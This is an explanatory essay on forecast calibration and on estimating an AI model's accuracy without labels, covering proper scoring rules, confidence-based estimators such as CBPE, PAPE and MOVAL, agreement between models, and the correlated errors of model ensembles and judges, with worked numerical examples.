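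Gokul and colleagues prove that, in sequential forecasting, no measure that separates calibrated from uncalibrated forecasters in the long run can completely remove the incentive to lie. But they construct measures for which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows.

### What calibration offers a decision-maker

Calibration is still useful to people who have to act on a probability, because they need to know whether they can take it at face value. Suppose an office uses system B from the earlier comparison, which gave 500 answers with 99% confidence and 500 with 90%. Checking an answer costs £2 and corrects any mistake, while an uncaught mistake costs £100. Checking is worth the money if the chance of a mistake is above 2%.

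An office that knew only the system's overall accuracy, 90%, would check all 1,000 answers and pay £2,000. If the system's confidence were calibrated, the office could save money by skipping the 500 answers with 99% confidence. It would expect to pay £500 for five mistakes among them and £1,000 to check the rest. But only 480 of those 500 answers were right, so the office would pay £2,000 for 20 mistakes and £1,000 for checks, £3,000 in total. It would pay less with system A, which is right only 70% of the time but reports 70% confidence, because it would check everything for £2,000.

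Gopalan and colleagues describe two guarantees that the office lacks with system B. If the forecasts are calibrated, the average loss is what the decision-maker expected from them ("no surprises"), and no other way of responding to the same forecasts would have done better ("no regrets"). Accuracy gives neither guarantee for decisions that depend on the probability of each answer. Public forecasters can also be poorly calibrated. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a probability of 65% to good outcomes that happened only 15% of the time, and that pessimistic pundits gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened about 12% of the time.

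Both guarantees cover only the information in the forecasts. A constant forecaster also offers no surprises and no regrets, but its user treats every case alike. Calibration holds only for groups, and as Torabian and Urner point out, a patient usually doesn't know who else received the same forecast. The share of people like this patient who fall ill may be quite different from the forecast.

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, ask how to choose between an informative forecaster and a calibrated one. In their example, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%. The other correctly says 0% or 100% on 99% of days, but on the remaining days says 49% when the chance of rain is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, yet the second is at least as good for every possible decision. Larger errors can cancel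 this advantage. Suppose a forecaster says 99% but is right only 90% of the time. Someone who trusts that forecast and bets £19 to win £1, which someone who hears 50% wouldn't do, will lose £1 per bet on average.

To compare any two forecasters, Feng and colleagues calculate the most that a user could gain by relying on one instead of the other, over all decisions with stakes of a standard size. They tried this on four older language models that forecast rain and Bitcoin prices. For one rain question, the usual scores disagreed:

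| Model | Brier score | ECE | Largest advantage over the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 |

Qwen had a slightly lower calibration error, but Gemini had a better Brier score and a larger possible advantage. Neither Brier score was impressive, since always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25.

Feng and colleagues also tested six common methods for recalibrating forecasts. The weakest was temperature scaling, which uses a single setting to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. In nearly half of the cases, the original forecasts were better than the adjusted ones by more than 0.05 for at least one kind of decision. This test is severe because it measures only the kind of decision harmed most and leaves out any that improve. But it shows that a method designed to improve calibration can make forecasts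 less useful to some people who rely on them.

### Scores that reward both qualities

The Brier score belongs to a family called proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. If the true chance of rain is 30%, the expected Brier score for a forecast of r is

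0.3 × (1 − r)² + 0.7 × r² = (r − 0.3)² + 0.21.

If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, forecasting 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while forecasting 50% gives 0.25 and forecasting 0% gives 0.30. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, and a forecast of 0% for an event that happens gets an infinite penalty.

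DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper scoring rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. For the Brier score, the refinement part is uncertainty minus resolution. A forecaster can therefore improve the score by correcting miscalibrated probabilities or by separating the cases better, but an equal loss in one part cancels a gain in the other. The constant forecaster does well on calibration, but because it has no resolution, the refinement part of its Brier score equals the full uncertainty.

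Proper scores are harder to interpret than a calibration error because they also depend on how predictable the events are. If 1% of card payments are fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a 1% chance of fraud has a Brier score of 0.0099. That looks better than the 0.019 of the forecaster who said 80% or 10%, although the fraud model doesn't distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. Brier scores can be compared only if they come from the same cases, or if each is reported with the score of a forecaster that gives every case in that set the same probability.

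They also need labels, because the outcome appears in the formula. The forecaster who said 80% before every event and 10% otherwise scored 0.019. If the same forecasts were assigned to the cases at random, the Brier score would be 0.313, worse than always saying 30%. An operator who has only the forecasts couldn't tell these two situations apart, because both show 80% in three cases out of ten and 10% in the other seven.

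## How confidence scores are turned into an accuracy estimate

An operator who has only the forecasts can't compute a Brier score, but can still average the forecasts. For system B, the average is 94.5%, which is 4.5 points above its true accuracy. Researchers have mostly treated average confidence as a crude baseline. Kivimäki and colleagues argue that it is undervalued, because under one condition its estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise as the batch grows.

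### When average confidence equals accuracy

The condition is calibration. Let S be the confidence of a randomly chosen live answer, and let C be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The proof takes two lines:

1. Calibration means that P(C = 1 | S = s) = s for every confidence level s.
2. Averaging both sides over the confidence levels, weighted by how often each occurs, gives P(C = 1) = E[S].

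P(C = 1) is the accuracy and E[S] is the average confidence. If system B were calibrated, it would get about 945 of its 1,000 answers right.

When calibration is imperfect, an operator needs to know how wrong the estimate can be. Sorting the answers into bins, as for ECE, gives

average confidence − accuracy = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × (conf(m) − acc(m))

ECE is the same sum, but with the absolute value of each gap. Without the absolute values, positive and negative gaps can cancel, so the error of the estimate can't exceed the ECE. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for accuracy and similar metrics.

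System B is overconfident in both bins, so its gaps don't cancel and the estimate is too high by the full 4.5 points. System C's two gaps cancel completely, so its estimate is exact despite an ECE of 0.10.

The bound has limited use because it depends on the calibration error of the new batch. Measuring that error requires labels, and an operator who had them could measure accuracy directly by counting the correct answers.

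### What the error bar covers

Even a perfectly calibrated system has lucky and unlucky batches. If system B were calibrated, its number of correct answers would behave like the number of heads from 1,000 unfair coins, half of which land heads 99% of the time and half 90%. Statisticians call this a Poisson binomial distribution. If the answers are independent, its variance is

Σᵢ sᵢ × (1 − sᵢ) = 500 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 500 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 50

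The standard deviation is therefore about 7 answers, and a 95% interval is 945 plus or minus about 14 answers. The operator would see an accuracy estimate of 94.5% plus or minus 1.4 points.

The true accuracy of 90% is far outside this interval. System B got 45 fewer answers right than expected, a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. The interval accounts for sampling noise but not miscalibration, because the calculation treats every confidence score as the true probability that the answer is right. A larger batch makes this worse, because with 100,000 answers in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to 0.14 points either side of 94.5%, but the estimate would still be 4.5 points too high.

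Kivimäki and colleagues tested the interval on simulated batches of 100 to 500 answers, with 10,000 trials for each size. The interval contained the batch's accuracy in about 95% of trials, as it should. But they had generated the correct answers from the confidence scores, so the simulated system was calibrated by design. Real errors may also come in clusters. If a faulty scanner spoils 200 X-rays at once, accuracy will vary more than the interval allows.

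### Confidence-based performance estimation

Accuracy can be a poor guide when one outcome is rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, describe a method that also covers other metrics, called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). Two of them work for NannyML, whose monitoring software includes it. For a system that sorts cases into two classes, the method works as follows:

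1. Use old labelled data to adjust the system's probabilities so that they match observed frequencies.
2. Give each new case its adjusted probability of being positive, for example of being spam.
3. For each case the system flags, add this probability to the expected number of true positives and the remainder to the expected number of false positives.
4. For each case it doesn't flag, add the probability to the expected number of false negatives and the remainder to the expected number of true negatives.
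5. Calculate the metric from the four totals.

Suppose a spam filter flags messages with a spam probability above 50%. It receives 100 messages with a probability of 90%, 100 with 60% and 800 with 5%. The expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 90 + 60 = 150 | 40 |
| Genuine | 10 + 40 = 50 | 760 |

The estimated accuracy is (150 + 760) / 1,000 = 91%. This equals the filter's average confidence in its labels, where its confidence in a "genuine" label is one minus the spam probability. The table also gives estimates of precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam (150 / 200 = 75%), and recall, the share of spam that the filter flags (150 / 190 = 79%).

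A small miscalibration can distort one metric much more than another. If 10% of the 800 unflagged messages are spam instead of 5%, the true accuracy is 87%, 4 points below the estimate, while the true recall is 65%, 14 points below the estimate. An operator who cares about missed spam needs good calibration among the messages the filter lets through, where spam is rare and errors are hard to find.

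Kivimäki and colleagues tested CBPE on eight datasets from TableShift, a public benchmark for models that face changed data. For each dataset, they trained a model and compared its estimated and true accuracy on samples of 500 cases. On data like the training data, the average error was below half a point for all eight. On the shifted data, the results varied widely:

| Dataset | Accuracy before shift | Accuracy after shift | Calibration error after shift | Error of accuracy estimate after shift |
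|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| Income | 83.1% | 81.3% | 5.7% | 1.7 points |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.3% | 3.9% | 3.6 points |
| Hypertension | 67.0% | 60.4% | 14.8% | 6.2 points |
| ASSISTments | 94.2% | 58.6% | 31.9% | 31.6 points |

An operator using the model on the shifted data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform, would have seen an estimated accuracy of about 90% when the true figure was below 60%. The earlier calibration check would not have revealed the problem, since the calibration error before the shift was only 0.26%, lower than for most of the other datasets. The benchmark doesn't establish which kind of shift occurred in each dataset, so the cause of the failure is unclear.

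For hypertension, the estimated precision was off by 11.4 points and the estimated recall by 6.4, but the estimated F1 score, which combines the two, was off by less than 0.1. An accurate estimate of one metric is therefore weak evidence that the other estimates are accurate.

### Two earlier methods

Difference of confidences, which Devin Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, allows for a system that is already miscalibrated. It assumes that accuracy changes by as much as average confidence does:

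estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

Suppose system B's 90% accuracy and 94.5% average confidence were measured on old labelled data, and its average confidence on a new batch is 92.5%. Confidence has fallen by 2 percentage points, so the method subtracts 2 points from the old accuracy and estimates 88%. The original version also used artificially distorted copies of the old data to estimate how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence.

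The simple version, difference of confidences, fails when accuracy falls much faster than confidence. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, the model trained on Telegram data lost 3 points of confidence and 21 points of accuracy between January and May. The method would have estimated its May accuracy at 83.6%, but it was actually 65.4%.

Average thresholded confidence, a method from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, uses the old labelled data to find a threshold where the share of answers with confidence above it equals the accuracy. If 900 of 1,000 old answers were right and 900 had a confidence above 62%, the threshold is 62%. If 840 of 1,000 new answers are above 62%, the estimated accuracy is 84%. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, but they have to vary enough for such a threshold to exist. System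 B uses only two confidence levels, so any threshold puts 0%, 50% or 100% of its answers above it, and none of these matches an accuracy of 90%.

The papers that introduced these methods disagreed about whether calibrating a model first improves the estimates. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that this is partly because earlier studies didn't report how well calibrated their models were. In their experiment, they created data with two features and two classes, trained seven common types of classifier, and then raised the share of hard cases from 20% to 60%. The relation between features and classes stayed the same, so this was pure covariate shift. They drew 1,000 batches of 500 cases at each of four levels of difficulty.

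In one version of the data, a straight line was the best boundary between the classes. In the other, the boundary was curved. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Straight, raw scores | Straight, calibrated scores | Curved, raw scores | Curved, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
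| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 12.6 |

With 500 cases and an accuracy of 90%, chance alone produces an average error of about 1.1 points, so an error of 1.3 points is close to the best possible result. Once the scores were calibrated, average confidence did at least as well as the more complicated methods. Its error also correlated with the calibration error at 0.98 and 0.99.

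The averages for the curved data combine models with very different results. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, average confidence stayed about 1 point off the true accuracy as accuracy fell from 92% to 87%. For logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, but the estimate stayed at about 79%. Before the shift, the calibrated version of this model had the lowest calibration error in the experiment, 0.1%.

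The logistic regression model behaved much like a constant forecaster. Its average confidence matched its accuracy on the original mix of cases, but its confidence hardly differed between easy and hard cases, so the average hardly changed when hard cases became more common. An accuracy estimate based on confidence therefore needs resolution as well as calibration to track a change in the mix of cases.

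### Adjusting for a new mix of inputs

The old labelled data in that experiment showed how often each model was wrong on hard cases, but average confidence doesn't use this information after the initial calibration. Białek and colleagues propose a method that does, called Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). It adds a new calibration step to CBPE:

1. Mix the old inputs with the new ones and train a separate classifier to tell them apart.
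2. Use this classifier to give each old input a weight, which is high if the input resembles the new data and low if it doesn't.
3. Repeat the calibration on the old labelled cases, counting each one according to its weight.
4. Apply the new calibration to the scores for the new data, then continue as in CBPE.

If h(x) is the classifier's probability that input x is new, the weight is

w(x) = (n_old / n_new) × h(x) / (1 − h(x))

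The spam filter with new customers in Madrid shows how this works. Among messages classified with 90% confidence, it was right on 95% of the English ones and 70% of the Spanish ones. Suppose there are 1,000 old messages at this level, of which 800 are in English, and 1,000 new ones, of which 500 are in English. An English message then has a 500 in 1,300 chance of being new, which gives it a weight of 0.625. A Spanish message has a 500 in 700 chance and a weight of 2.5. The weighted share correct is

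0.8 × 0.625 × 95% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 70% = 82.5%

PAPE therefore replaces a score of 90% with 82.5%, which is the filter's true accuracy on these messages after the change. CBPE would leave the score at 90%, because the filter is equally confident in both languages and the scores alone don't show that the mix of languages has changed.

Weighting old cases in this way is the usual approach to calibration under covariate shift, according to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026). It can't help with inputs unlike any in the old data. If the filter starts to receive Portuguese messages and the old data contains none, there are no labelled cases to give more weight. If the old data contains only five, each gets a large weight and the result depends heavily on those five.

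Białek and colleagues, most of whom work for NannyML, tested PAPE on US census data. They trained five types of model on 2015 data for five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states, such as whether a person's income is above a certain level. They used 2016 as the labelled reference data and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018. After they removed small datasets and very poor models, 959 combinations of task, state and model remained, with 36,675 batches of 2,000 people.

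They divided each error by the standard error of the metric, meaning its typical random variation between samples of 2,000. On this scale, the average errors were:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing has changed | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Weighting the old results directly | 1.04 | 1.07 |
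| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Random variation means that even someone who knew a model's exact long-run performance would score about 0.8, so PAPE came close to the limit. But the practical gain in accuracy estimates was small. For a model with 80% accuracy, where one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, PAPE would be off by about 0.9 points on average, CBPE by 1.0, and assuming that nothing had changed by 1.4. The gain for the F1 score was larger. Census data change slowly between neighbouring years, so the test gives little evidence about sudden changes.

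### Tests on medical images

Medical images are a harder test, because hospitals use different scanners and treat different patients. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect three conditions in chest X-rays, using three large public datasets. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 points on new images from a model's own dataset and 5 points on images from the other two.

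CBPE did much worse on precision and the F1 score, even on images from the model's own dataset. Flühmann and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration. They left out the calibration step after early trials showed no clear benefit, so the result is little evidence of how CBPE performs with well-calibrated scores. Their own extension of average thresholded confidence, which sets separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions, did best overall.

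They also created shifts of known size. In one experiment, they added white bars to the X-rays so that the bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images, and the model learned to rely on them. When they reduced the share of matching images in the test set, accuracy fell, and the estimates also fell but remained too high.

In another experiment, they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs, originally 38%, from 5% to 95%. All the methods made large errors on at least some metrics, as one would expect from basic probability. Suppose that half of the patients with a certain kind of X-ray are ill when the overall share is 38%. If the overall share falls to 5% and the disease looks the same, only about 8% of them are ill. A model that still gives them a 50% chance is badly miscalibrated. PAPE can't reliably correct this, because it assumes that the chance of illness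 for a given X-ray stays the same.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that deals with part of this problem by calibrating each predicted class separately. Models trained mostly on common conditions tend to be overconfident when they predict a common condition and underconfident when they predict a rare one, and a single correction for all predictions can hide both errors.

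Suppose a model examined 1,000 skin lesions. It called 900 of them harmless moles, with 95% confidence, and was right about 90% of those. It called the other 100 melanomas, with 60% confidence, and was right about 80% of those. Its average confidence was 91.5% and its accuracy was 89%, so a single correction would subtract 2.5 points from every score. Now suppose that at a specialist clinic, half of the model's predictions are melanoma. If its confidence and accuracy for each predicted class stay the same, the single correction gives an accuracy estimate of 75%. Correcting each class separately gives 85%, which is the true accuracy.

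MOVAL also averages several estimates based on different ways of measuring confidence. Li and colleagues tested it on six tasks in 6,572 settings, many of which they created by distorting images. Across the three classification tasks, the best existing method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4.86 points, and MOVAL's by 3.09. On one of these tasks, which used skin images from seven outside collections, estimates from uncorrected confidence were off by an average of 20.8 points, and MOVAL's by 3.9.

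These are large improvements, but an error of 3.9 points would still matter to a clinic that requires 90% accuracy and gets an estimate of 92%. MOVAL's estimates of precision in the classification tasks were off by 24 points on average, and Li and colleagues advise against relying on those estimates alone. They also chose a different combination of methods for each task and metric, and an operator with a new task and no labels for the new data may not choose as well.

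All these tests involved models that choose between fixed categories. For language models, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured calibration on maths questions in languages not used for calibration. When confidence came from the probabilities the models assigned to their own text, the average calibration error was 0.14. An accuracy estimate based on those probabilities could therefore be wrong by up to 14 percentage points on average, or by less if overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancelled out.

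### Why every method needs an assumption

Every method described here calculates its estimate from the old labelled data, the new inputs and the system's scores. If all three are identical in two situations, the estimate must be the same in both, even if the correct answers are different. If accuracy is 90% in one situation and 75% in the other, any estimate will be wrong by at least 7.5 percentage points in one of them.

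A concept shift can create such a pair. Suppose system B answers customers' questions about a shop's refund policy. The shop changes the policy overnight, but nobody updates the system. Customers ask the same questions, and the system gives the same answers with the same confidence. The day before, 480 of the answers given with 99% confidence and 420 of those given with 90% confidence were right. Now only 400 and 350 are right, so accuracy has fallen to 75%.

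| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Difference of confidences | 90% | 90% |
| CBPE or PAPE, calibrated on the old answers | 90% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 75% |

The methods that use old labels correct the original overconfidence, so their estimates are exact before the change but 15 points too high afterwards. PAPE doesn't help because the old and new questions are the same, so it gives every old case a weight of about 1. The interval around average confidence also stays at 1.4 points either side.

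Collecting more unlabelled data wouldn't solve this. Kivimäki and colleagues call the problem under concept shift "fundamentally unidentifiable", even for someone who knows the old data and the new inputs perfectly. Li and colleagues write that estimating performance without labels is impossible in general unless one assumes some relationship between calibration on the old data and correctness on the new data. The choice of assumption also matters, as it did for the filter that flagged every message with a link.

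Recalibrating the system without new labels also requires an assumption. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) proposes a correction for models that classify the members of a network, such as users of a social media site. The correction needs an estimate of the model's accuracy on the new data, and the paper acknowledges that the correction is only as reliable as that estimate. Using average confidence as the estimate would be circular, because average confidence is a good estimate of accuracy only if the model is already calibrated. Estimates that compare several models require assumptions about how the models' errors are related.

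### When an operator can rely on the estimate

An estimate based on confidence is sound if the system is calibrated on the current batch, or if the operator has corrected its scores using old data that still apply. The operator can't confirm this from the scores, but may have other good reasons to believe it. When a hospital replaces a scanner, for example, the images change, but patients still have the same diseases and doctors define them the same way. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for changes of this kind. This assumption is much less safe in fraud detection, because criminals deliberately change what fraud looks like.

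The old data also have to cover the new inputs and include enough examples. Li and colleagues found that MOVAL needed about 60 labelled examples per class for stable classification results. The new batch has to be large enough too. With 100 answers at 90% confidence, sampling noise alone gives an interval of about 6 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to detect a 3-point fall in accuracy.

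Several signs should make an operator doubt the estimate:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** Kivimäki and colleagues recommend monitoring inputs as well as confidence, because a model's scores mean little for inputs unlike any it has seen. If PAPE's extra classifier can almost always tell old inputs from new ones, few of the old cases are comparable.
- **Conflicting confidence measures.** MOVAL's measures all match the model's accuracy on the old data. If they give very different estimates on the new data, the link between confidence and correctness may have changed.
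- **A different mix of predictions.** If a model that used to call 10% of lesions melanomas now calls 30% melanomas, the disease may have become more common among its patients, which can ruin calibration.

Li and colleagues recommend manual review or more labels if the confidence measures conflict, if the estimated mix of classes moves far from the old one, or if the estimated accuracy falls below what the application requires. For more severe shifts, they advise checking calibration on a small labelled sample of the new data.

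None of these signs would have appeared after the shop changed its refund policy, because the questions, answers and confidence scores all stayed the same. To notice the problem, the operator would have had to hear about the new policy, receive complaints from customers or compare some of the answers with the new rules.

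## How other models are used in place of correct answers

A second AI system might have revealed the shop's mistake if it had learned the new refund policy. Its answers would have differed from the first system's, and the operator could have looked up which was right. If it had also learned the old policy, the two systems would have agreed on every answer, including the wrong ones.

Operators who compare models hope to be in the first situation. One kind of comparison has been proven to give the right error rate if the models meet a calibration condition.

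### Disagreement as an estimate of the error rate

Suppose someone trains a large number of networks on the same yes-or-no task, changing only random details such as the order of the training examples. On some questions, 90% of the networks say yes. Call this share q and treat it as the group's confidence in "yes". The group is calibrated if "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions on which 90% of the networks say yes, and likewise for every other value of q. In that case, two networks disagree as often as one network is wrong:

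1. Pick two networks at random. The chance that the first says yes and the second says no is q(1 − q). The reverse is equally likely, so they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q).
2. Now compare one random network with the correct answer. For a share q of these questions the correct answer is yes, and the network is wrong with probability 1 − q. For the other 1 − q the correct answer is no, and the network is wrong with probability q. The error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
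3. The two rates are equal at every value of q, so they are also equal over all the questions together.

If 90% of networks answer "yes" to each question in a group, two networks disagree on 18% of the questions on average. When the networks are calibrated on that group, "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, so the average error rate is also 18%. Another network's answers can therefore be used in place of the correct answers to estimate the error rate. This fails if the networks are overconfident. If "yes" is correct for only 70% of the questions, two networks still disagree on 18% of them, but the error rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%.

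Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, proved this result, including for questions with more than two possible answers. Earlier researchers had noticed the pattern in networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds for networks trained on the same data, which makes it much cheaper to use. For one test they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and trained 100 networks in each of four ways:

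| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting values | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting values only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

These are close matches, because two networks that are each wrong on a third of the images could disagree on anywhere from none to two-thirds of them. The match was less reliable when Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image, such as photographs, and tested them on another, such as cartoons. Among networks first trained on a large general image collection, the match roughly held for most pairs of styles but failed for three, including training on photographs and testing on sketches.

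After reading a draft of Kirsch and Gal's reply, which called the method circular, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the circularity to the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also showed that disagreement equals the error rate implied by the group's own vote shares, so it is closely related to average confidence and isn't a new kind of evidence. When they tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 on a second collection with the same categories but partly different sources, calibration became markedly worse. But the error rate rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, which the calibration theory doesn't explain. Rising disagreement can therefore be a useful warning even when it isn't an accurate estimate of the error rate.

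*Bound to Disagree* (2026) replaces calibration with a guaranteed limit on the second model's error rate. In a simple version of the reasoning, the first model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the second or where the second is wrong too. If theory limits the second model's error rate to 10% and the two disagree on 5% of cases, the first model is wrong on at most 15%. But such guarantees normally come from labelled data and cover only new cases from the same source.

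### A monitor for brain scans

A hospital usually can't inspect the inner workings of a commercial AI product, but it can run other models alongside it. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried this at Stanford with an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding in the brain. They trained five models of different designs for the same task and ran them on 2,919 CT scans. Radiologists were meant to have more confidence in the product's result when more of the five models agreed with it.

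| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

The comparison helped, since the product was wrong four times as often when at least one model disagreed with it. But all five models agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 mistakes, nearly a quarter. Fang and colleagues describe these cases as 4% of all scans. For a radiologist looking at a unanimous result, the relevant figure is 8.5%, the product's error rate on scans where all five models agreed with it.

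Chance can't explain so many shared mistakes. If the five models made errors independently, each on a fifth of the scans (about the same rate as the product), we would expect all five to repeat fewer than one of the product's 592 mistakes. Fang and colleagues looked at the 138 scans and found that most showed either extremely subtle bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding. These features misled the product and the five models in the same way.

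The value of such a monitor also depends on how common the disease is. When the product reported no bleeding but all five models disagreed, the radiologist was supposed to take a closer look. Fang and colleagues calculated that if 30% of patients had bleeding, this would improve accuracy by 3.4% and cause false alarms in 1.1% of cases. If 5% had bleeding, accuracy would improve by 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases. The monitor needs no labels while it runs, but training the five models required labelled scans. The models generally became better at detecting the product's errors with more training scans, until the benefit began to level off at about 10,000.

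### How often two models are wrong together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate shared mistakes into two causes. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims, and the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 3.7%. A correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, so the second model never catches the first one's mistakes.

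A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 language models from five families, which judged claims from five datasets. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

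Using a checker from a different model family helped only a little because the models' individual error rates mattered more. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so an operator gains more from an accurate checker than from an unrelated one. The operator needs labels to find out which checker is accurate on its own data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, more accurate pairs are more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two older models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although they have no publicly known connection.

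This limits what a larger panel can achieve. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses a standard formula for averaging. If k judges have biases with a correlation of ρ, they remove bias about as well as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 count as 1.1. Averaging their scores removes most of the random noise, so the result looks precise, but nearly all of the bias remains. For the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between errors was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

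Errors were even more strongly correlated among three language models that forecast real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlation averaged 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters.

A majority vote among models can be wrong because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An operator could therefore have lost accuracy by using the majority vote instead of the best model, though identifying the best model requires labeled questions.

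### Asking the same model again

An operator with only one language model can ask it the same question many times and treat the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. The proof about disagreement also applies here, because two answers sampled from one model are like answers from two networks in a group. The proof again requires the shares to be calibrated.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, checked whether they are. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants put questions to models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, sampling 50 answers each time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, the results were:

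| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer correct | Wrong when agreement was at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with itself most but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Using its average agreement to estimate its accuracy would have given a figure 41 points too high. Ding shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement came from the models favouring certain positions in the list, regardless of the content of the answers.

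In every comparison, questions with more agreement were still more likely to have a correct majority answer, although the rank correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59. Ding concludes that agreement can help to decide which questions should get more computing time, but not which answers to accept without checking. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. In a smaller check on three later Claude models, the most advanced one also showed high agreement on wrong answers. For the two smaller models, such wrong answers matched those of the GPT models more often than chance would explain.

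### Consistency checks

Forecasts have to obey the laws of probability, so some mistakes can be found before anyone knows the outcome. If a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass this year and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one forecast is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such contradictions by the profit a bettor could make from them. The forecasts in this example imply that a ticket paying £1 if the bill passes is worth 60p, and that a ticket paying £1 if it doesn't is also worth 60p. A bettor who sells both tickets at those prices collects £1.20, pays out £1 and keeps 20p whether or not the bill passes.

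*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* reports that some consistency checks correlated strongly with the Brier score across a range of forecasters, so it recommends them for comparing forecasters on questions that won't resolve for years. But the correlation was measured on questions with known outcomes, and relying on it for long-range questions assumes that it holds for them too.

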